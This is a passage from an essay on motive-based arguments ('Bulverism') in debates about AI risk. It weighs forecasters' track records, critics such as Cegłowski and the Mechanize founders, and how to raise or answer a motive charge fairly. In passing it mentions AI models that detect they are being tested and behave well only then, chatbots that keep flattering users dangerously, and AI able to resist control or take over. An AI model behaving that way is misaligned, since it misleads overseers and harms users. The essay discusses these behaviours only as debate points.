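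The result has limits. AI Impacts notes that human-level AI would not by itself save anybody from dying, whereas uploading might, so the law could hold for uploading but fail for human-level AI. Kelly also did a small search for singularity predictions, and found only that many people expected it within their lifetimes. That looser pattern can't show whether the predictions were wishful, because people with good reasons to expect AI soon would show it too. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion post on Bostrom's book, treats a selection effect as a worse problem than the law. People who expect AI soon are more likely to build a career around it and to publish a date, so published dates would tend to be early even without wishful thinking.

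### Forecasts from people with something to sell

The charge that AI companies exaggerate for money also implies that people who profit from excitement about AI should predict faster progress than occurs, and that people with nothing at stake should predict more accurately.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared several groups' predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb was that if they said something would happen in six months, it would happen in six to 18. AI experts had expected slower progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by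 the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

The experts' forecasts don't fit a simple version of the charge. AI researchers also benefit from excitement about their field, but in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

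AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering tally. It tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by August had come true. The misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that it would write 90 percent of code. But five forecasts is a small sample, and prominent forecasts are unusually likely to be extreme. The Ledger also counts a forecast as missed whether the event comes a month late or ten years late. A company leader whose predictions always came true a year late would fail nearly every item on such a list and still do well by Todd's measure.

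So the leaders' errors leaned in the direction their interests would suggest, but other people's errors were larger. This doesn't show that money had no effect on the leaders. They see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, and this knowledge may have offset a bias. They were also lucky that progress was fast in this period, since anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have scored well. Todd also had a stake in the result, because he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he published his misses too. One was his forecast that models would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

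All these forecasts were about capability, such as test scores and revenue, not about whether capable systems would be dangerous. A chief executive who correctly predicted how well AI would do mathematics in 2026 might be completely wrong about whether people can control it.

### Valentine's test for 2028

In mid-2025 a LessWrong writer who posts as Valentine proposed a test with a set date. His *Consider chilling out in 2028* accepted that there was a real concern about AI, but suggested that the desperate tone of the people who discussed it came partly from something else. Many of them, he suggested, may have suffered a trauma in infancy, before they had words for it. On this account, the pain coloured how they saw the world, and talking about doom was a way of crying to be held. When others in the group agreed that everything was terrifying, it felt a little like comfort, but never enough,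 so the talk had to become more alarming.

He expected people to say in 2028 that "timelines are maybe a little longer than we once thought" but that human-level AI was still just around the corner. If the situation in January 2028, then 31 months away, felt "basically like it does today", he wanted the community to stop and reconsider its focus on doom.

One reader commented that the trauma theory was too much like Bulverism. Valentine had to look the word up. He answered that he wasn't assuming anyone was wrong, and that he hoped people could agree on signs that would show whether he was right, then check back later. Another commenter set out the reasoning in steps:

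1. A group argues that an AI takeover by 2030 is plausible.
2. Valentine assumes that the group must be wrong because its members are traumatized.
3. He concludes that the argument is flawed, and also that the group cannot judge whether it is, because the trauma distorts their judgment.

The commenter thought the second half of step 3 made the argument worse than ordinary Bulverism, because it teaches people to distrust their own perception. They also asked how the trauma theory could apply to people outside LessWrong who had reached the same conclusion. If those outsiders' argument was sound, a traumatized group adopting it would not make it unsound.

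Step 2 is a little unfair to Valentine, who said the danger was "probably not as dire as it always seems", not that it was imaginary. But Yudkowsky's rule on psychologizing would have required him to show that the alarm exceeded the evidence before offering the trauma theory, and he didn't. He still did better than most people who make motive charges, because he labelled the theory as a guess, admitted that innocent people would find it hard to disprove, and proposed a date for checking it.

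The date was the weak point. A commenter replied that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that about 80 percent of registered predictions would give no reason to change course in 2028. Valentine conceded that he "honestly didn't know that". He had been paying attention to the most widely shared forecasts, especially *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems become superintelligent during 2027. Another commenter noted that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence that AI was coming more slowly, but not much evidence of how dangerous it would be when it came.

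Forecasts have since moved both later and earlier, rather than steadily later as he expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in the same thread that his timelines had lengthened by about a year. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

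If they are even roughly right, January 2028 will not feel basically like 2025, and Valentine's condition for reconsidering won't apply. That would not refute him, because he predicted that the talk would become ever more dire, and a believer in the trauma theory could count the November update as another example. People who doubt the forecasters' state of mind need evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as the FrontierMath scores, which rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent nine months later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised that figure to about 75 percent with data up to July. The scenario was too fast, but one would not expect these results if people had imagined the whole trend out of fear.

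Valentine's test could support his theory but could hardly count against it. A fairer test would be to look at how the group responds to good news, since people who need to believe in doom should resist such news. There is a little evidence on this in his own comment thread, where one participant wrote that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to have timelines lengthening again.

### Two accounts from the inside

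People sometimes report their own motives, and two such reports support opposite conclusions. One is from Valentine, who helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills to people who worried about AI, after spending about a decade trying to save the world. He writes that he realized in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

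The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, describes how researchers can be tempted to ignore the risks of their work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalled reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling advanced AI. He understood the argument but continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He explained that researchers want to think of themselves as doing good, so they brush such thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

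Both men admitted something unflattering, which makes them more believable about themselves. But each was describing a former self he now disagreed with, and people may not treat their former selves any more fairly than they treat other opponents. Each also generalized from his own case, Valentine to "lots of very smart people" and Bengio to human nature. One commenter under Valentine's post didn't recognize himself in the description. He wrote that his mood was not especially dour and that he would work about as hard if his timelines were 15 years longer.

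Bengio's account is more useful to someone trying to judge the risk, because he also gives reasons. He had set the danger aside partly because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. Then he spent a couple of months looking for ChatGPT's failures and was increasingly impressed, and he found GPT-4 better still. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. His wish to think well of his work may explain why he didn't look harder in 2019, but a reader can assess the estimate by looking at what the systems could do. Valentine explains what the fear did for him but gives no comparable reasons, and he could have been addicted to the fear whether or not the world was in danger.

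## Making and answering a motive charge in a debate

Lewis would have a critic finish with the argument before bringing up a motive, even if she has good evidence of it. The best defence of judging the speaker first is that a clever person can build a convincing case for almost anything, and nobody can check every case. Listeners who can't tell good cases from bad ones may do better to consider who is making them.

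### Visitors in robes

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, made this defence in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk to web developers in Zagreb. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. After an hour's conversation, their case seems ironclad. Someone taking the inside view would judge that case on its merits, while someone taking the outside view would notice the robes, the remote compound and the creepy way the visitors speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult.

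Cegłowski drew on what Scott Alexander calls "epistemic learned helplessness". As a young man, Alexander read alternative histories by crackpots and found each one convincing until he read the rebuttal, which convinced him too. Because the histories contradicted each other, he decided that he could not trust his own judgment of such things. Cegłowski recognized the problem from his own experience of listening to late-night radio shows about UFOs, after which he once ended up parked under a streetlight, sure that aliens were about to abduct him.

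A likelihood ratio shows when this attitude makes sense. Suppose that a skilled advocate would convince a listener 90 percent of the time if a strange claim were true, and 80 percent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio of being convinced is then only 1.125, so a listener who gave the claim a 1 percent chance should raise that to about 1.1 percent. He can't trust rebuttals either. If he learns almost nothing from being convinced by Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, he also learns almost nothing from being convinced by Cegłowski's talk. He should go back to what he believed before or ask people who are better judges, and neither means deciding that the danger is imaginary.

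Cegłowski gives eleven arguments against Bostrom before he turns to what he calls "The Outside Argument". He is not guilty of Bulverism in Lewis's strict sense, because he explains why he thinks people worried about AI are wrong before he criticizes the people themselves. However, he also asks listeners who still believe the case for AI risk to hold back, because he finds "something unpleasant" in the culture around it. Listeners who were not persuaded by the eleven arguments have only the Outside Argument as a reason to do so.

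Most of Cegłowski's argument describes what belief in AI risk does to people. He says it makes them grandiose about trillions of future lives and fills the industry with rich men who think they are Batman. A true belief could have the same effects, so they don't show that this one is false. He comes closer to explaining why people believe it when he calls it a religion: the AI is all-knowing and all-powerful, it offers immortality, and its prophets need money. He ends by comparing believers to children in a tent who are frightened by their own shadows. This anticipates Chiang's projection argument by a year and has the same weakness.

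### Whether AI risk belongs with the cults

Part of the comparison is fair. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, recounts salvation stories and abusive experiments in the rationalist community, and thinks this history matters now that its alumni are asking for public trust on AI. The history is a reason to give their word less weight, but it has little bearing on Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who built their reputations in university research. The robed visitors are also waiting for a spaceship nobody else can see, whereas several large companies say openly that they are trying to build what the worriers fear.

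Fears about AI can also be compared to secular fears. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), nearly every Western thinker began to worry after the First World War that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilization. The obvious cause was what machine guns had just done. Cegłowski opens with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. He calls this a legitimate concern, and they answered it by calculating. Someone who judged the concern only by its outward form would have grouped it with end-times prophecies without learning whether nitrogen in the atmosphere could ignite.

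Failed warnings count against the people who made them. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cited Malthus, the Y2K bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Its reviewer added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. Counting failed predictions of human extinction also has a problem, since nobody would be alive to count a correct one.

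An article published by the Social Science Research Council takes the comparison much further. It describes the AI apocalypse as "no different than the ones of yesteryears" and concludes that the warnings matter less as a guide to policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. The same reasoning would have put nuclear war in the same category as the Last Judgement.

### Cegłowski's arguments ten years on

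AI progress has made several of the eleven arguments outdated. Cegłowski thought an AI would need a long childhood, perhaps decades, learning at human speed. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls a 2022 debate about models that could not add one trophy to two trophies. By October 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Cegłowski also pictured an AI stuck on a server, able to act only by persuading people, but developers now routinely give their systems tools. He called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment", but researchers now regularly run experiments on it.

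Cegłowski also doubted that intelligence was a single quantity that could keep increasing. Alexander answers that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in either. This weakens the objection a good deal, though it doesn't show how far the trend will go. Cegłowski was right that progress would come from pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks. He concluded that an AI would have no obvious way to improve itself, but it could do so by taking over the research used to train its successor.

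Other points are still open. He argued that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a brilliant machine might not pursue one simple goal. He also argued that intelligence doesn't guarantee victory, and cited the Australian soldiers who lost to emus in the 1930s. One of his eleven arguments supports the case for worrying about AI risk. He asks how programmers who can't even build a secure webcam could build a safe superintelligence on the first try. Yudkowsky asks much the same question.

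### Two critics from 2025

A good way to read a critic is to separate the passages that argue against a view from those that explain why people hold it, then see how much is left without the explanations.

The headline of Sigal Samuel's Vox article, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, is purely a diagnosis. The text is much fairer and treats both camps as having worldviews. One camp expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and the other sees AI as a normal technology like electricity. Samuel found each view convincing while she was reading it, like the drawing that can look like a rabbit and then a duck. She took this as a clue that she was dealing with worldviews instead of two sets of arguments.

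It is a weak clue, because arguments can also be hard to weigh when each rests on many assumptions. But Samuel doesn't use it to dismiss anyone. She tells readers to examine each story critically, and sets out the worriers' argument that companies grow their models from data without understanding the result. Her evidence includes chatbots that kept flattering users in dangerous ways after their makers had tried to stop it. All of this would hold without the word "worldview". However, nothing she reports about Yudkowsky supports the headline's word "selling". He first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence, then changed his mind.

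In the second piece, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that year. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work with AI, so they would lose a great deal if governments acted on the book. They hint at this in their first sentence, where they say their critics think their work will destroy the world.

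The best argument from Barnett and colleagues doesn't depend on trusting them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution and argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can only adjust the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training an AI is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, where the child will predictably grow up to condemn it. They also expect AI systems to spend a long time at a middle level of power, able to resist control in some situations but not to take over the world, which would let developers find and fix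 problems.

The Mechanize founders' reading of the evidence needs more care. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited bad AI behaviour as a sign of alien drives, including the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his Mechanize co-founders answer that this behaviour is human, since Hitler was human, and that it is rare. One commenter objected that a mind needn't be alien to be dangerous, because a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster. The founders add that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. How reassuring that is depends on how hard anyone has looked, and the founders' business interest is relevant here.

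They call the book's method "more theology than science" only after that. They mean that it makes untestable claims about ultrapowerful beings, supports them with parables, and ends in a choice between alignment and extinction. This is mostly a complaint about method, which a reader can check against the book. But in one heading they write that the authors use unfalsifiable theories "to mask their lack of evidence". That is a charge about intention, and the text below the heading offers no evidence for it. Calling the theory unfalsifiable also fits badly with their claim that everyday experience of AI counts against it, because experience can't count against an unfalsifiable theory.

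### Wishful thinking as a charge against developers

People who worry about AI risk also make motive charges. The physicist Max Tegmark praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and called the competition to build smarter-than-human machines "a suicide race, fueled by wishful thinking".

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the wishful thinking at length in an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*. They ask why anyone would build something that will kill its builders, and suggest that developers have become used to extreme risk and underestimate how hard the problem is, as people starting a big project usually do. They also suspect that many executives who talk about extinction don't believe in it deep down.

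One argument in the supplement doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it can't be dismissed as mind reading. Bridge engineers aim to keep the chance of serious structural failure over fifty years below 1 in 100,000. Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. By his own estimate, the risk is at least 10,000 times what a bridge engineer would accept. He could reply that nobody is offering a safer alternative.

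The diagnosis is more careful than most. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it to readers of a book that has already made the case, and they mark their guesses with "we suspect" and "Or so we guess", much as Yudkowsky's old rule on labelling required. They conclude that it doesn't matter in the end how executives excuse what they do.

Even so, any executive would struggle to prove them wrong. If he puts the risk at 20 percent, they conclude that he can't deny the danger but doesn't want to worry people. If he says that AI will probably end the world but there will be great companies in the meantime, they conclude that he doesn't believe his own words. They also write that the people who "genuinely understood" the threat did not start AI companies, which makes starting one proof of not understanding it. Elon Musk's own words are better evidence. He said in June 2025 that even if AI turned out badly,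 he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

Diagnosing an opponent's motive can add little to an argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that two sceptics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make good points about misleading benchmarks and slow adoption, then says that they make them "with the implicit intention of minimizing the impact of AI". That intention would not make the points any worse.

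### Trying the charge at home

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, funds much of the work on AI risk. Its members often have employers and friends who share its beliefs, and they may wait decades to learn whether their work helped. They would expect research done under these conditions at an oil company to be biased.

Even a small, unconscious bias can distort a conclusion. Suppose an analyst estimates how much good her organization does by multiplying twenty numbers. If she rounds each one up by 5 percent, the result is more than two and a half times too high, though no reviewer would object to any single number. But a reviewer could check how many of the mistakes favour the organization. If honest mistakes are equally likely to go either way, at least nine out of ten would favour it only about 1 percent of the time.

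Self-selection can also produce agreement within an organization without anyone being biased. People who find the case for AI risk convincing apply to safety organizations, and people who think the risk is manageable apply to AI companies, so both end up with sincere staff who agree with their colleagues. An outsider who notices the agreement may blame money or groupthink, even though most of the staff held the same views before they were hired.

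Motives also affect which arguments people bother to make well. Suppose a hundred equally able people hear the case for AI risk. Ten believe it, and some of them quit their jobs to write books and answer every objection. Most of the other ninety go back to work, and those who do write about it mostly dislike the ten or find them funny. A newcomer will then find careful books on one side and sneering blog posts on the other, whether or not the ten are right.

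This limits the earlier point that a weak case from a capable advocate counts against a claim. That holds only if the advocate tried. An article someone wrote in a weekend is poor evidence that the view it attacks is correct. It isn't evidence that the view is wrong either, even if the view's supporters are the more motivated side. The people who campaigned to save the ozone layer were more motivated than their opponents, and they were right. One remedy is to pay capable people who don't already care about the question to study it. The Forecasting Research Institute paid superforecasters to study AI risk and discuss it with worried people, and the superforecasters ended up much less worried than the people they talked to. Superforecasters as a group have since turned out to have underestimated the speed of AI progress, so their answer isn't final, but it didn't come from people who had volunteered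 because they were alarmed or annoyed.

### How to make the charge

A critic who still wants to raise a motive can do it in five steps.

1. State the claim in words its supporters would accept.
2. Say why it is wrong, or why the evidence for it is weak.
3. Label the diagnosis as a diagnosis, and say how sure of it you are.
4. Name something that would show the diagnosis to be false.
5. Apply it to your own side.

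Steps 3 to 5 are worthless without step 2. A critic who can't complete step 2 should say that she doesn't know whether the claim is true, and raise the motive only as a reason to trust the speaker less.

Take an invented charge against worriers: "Doomers just need a religion." A legitimate version is longer and less fun:

> "You say that AI trained by today's methods will end up with goals nobody chose. I think that's unlikely, because training shapes a network too directly. I also suspect, without much evidence, that the idea appeals to people who have lost a faith. If I'm right about that, worried researchers should be former believers more often than unworried ones of the same age and country. If they aren't, I'll drop the suspicion. My own side likes a comforting story too, that technology always works out."

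An invented charge from the other side is "You only think it's safe because of your stock options." This could become:

> "You say your tests will catch dangerous behaviour before release. I doubt it, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during tests. You also own shares that would fall if the release were delayed, and I think this makes you quicker to accept a good result. I'd take that back if colleagues without shares read the results the same way. I work for a campaign that raises more money when people are scared, so my account of the tests needs checking too."

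In his 2026 letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander addressed the arguments before making personal charges, though he did not show restraint. He had accused Pinker of personal attacks and challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate, denied the accusation and gave his reasons for doubting AI doom. Alexander replied that he would answer those arguments first and then move on to "directly impugning your honor", so readers who cared only about AI could stop halfway. He also admitted that he would have enjoyed watching Pinker squirm on a stage, but that has no bearing on how capable future AI models will be.

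The first part does include something personal, a list of occasions since 2019 when Pinker doubted that AI would get much better. Such a track record is a fair guide to how far to trust someone's next forecast, and Alexander's forecasts can be judged the same way. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, and Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which range from one in five to one in three.

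### How to answer it

The person accused can concede whatever is true in the charge, point to evidence that doesn't depend on trusting them, and return to the original claim. Denying the charge tends to fail, because a guilty person would deny it too. For example, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in Duncan).

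That autumn, the science writer Philip Ball still made the charge in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presenting the danger of extinction as "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Someone worried about extinction could concede that AI companies benefit when people think their products are immensely powerful, then point out that Yudkowsky and Bostrom published warnings before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, which anyone can check from the publication dates.

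After that, she should return to the question. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, says that when a book claims we are all going to die, the only thing that matters is whether it is correct. A review in Lawfare breaks that down into questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The two sides could argue about any of these without discussing anyone's motives.

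The engineer with the stock options can answer in the same way. She can admit that she owns the shares and that their price depends on the release, then name the outside laboratory that repeated the tests. She still has to answer the critic's real point, that the model may have detected that it was being tested.

### Crying Bulverism

People can also use the word "Bulverism" to escape fair questions. For example, a company's head of safety might tell a parliamentary committee that unpublished tests show its new model is harmless. If a member asks him whether his bonus depends on the release date, he might dismiss the question as Bulverism.

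The member's question isn't Bulverism, because she is asking how far to trust a man who wants to be believed, not claiming that the model is dangerous. The three questions about a speaker's motive allow this. It would be Bulverism if she had said, "Of course it's dangerous, and you can't see it because of your bonus." It is also legitimate to ask how far to trust a campaigner who reports alarming conversations with unnamed employees of an AI company and then won't say who pays her.

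The head of safety could make his bonus matter much less by publishing the tests. If he has a good reason to keep them secret, such as not wanting to teach anyone how to misuse the model, he can show them privately to an independent examiner. Either way, he can answer the question about the bonus in one sentence. By accusing the member of a fallacy, he has changed the subject from his interests to the way she argues, and the committee still doesn't know what he stands to gain.
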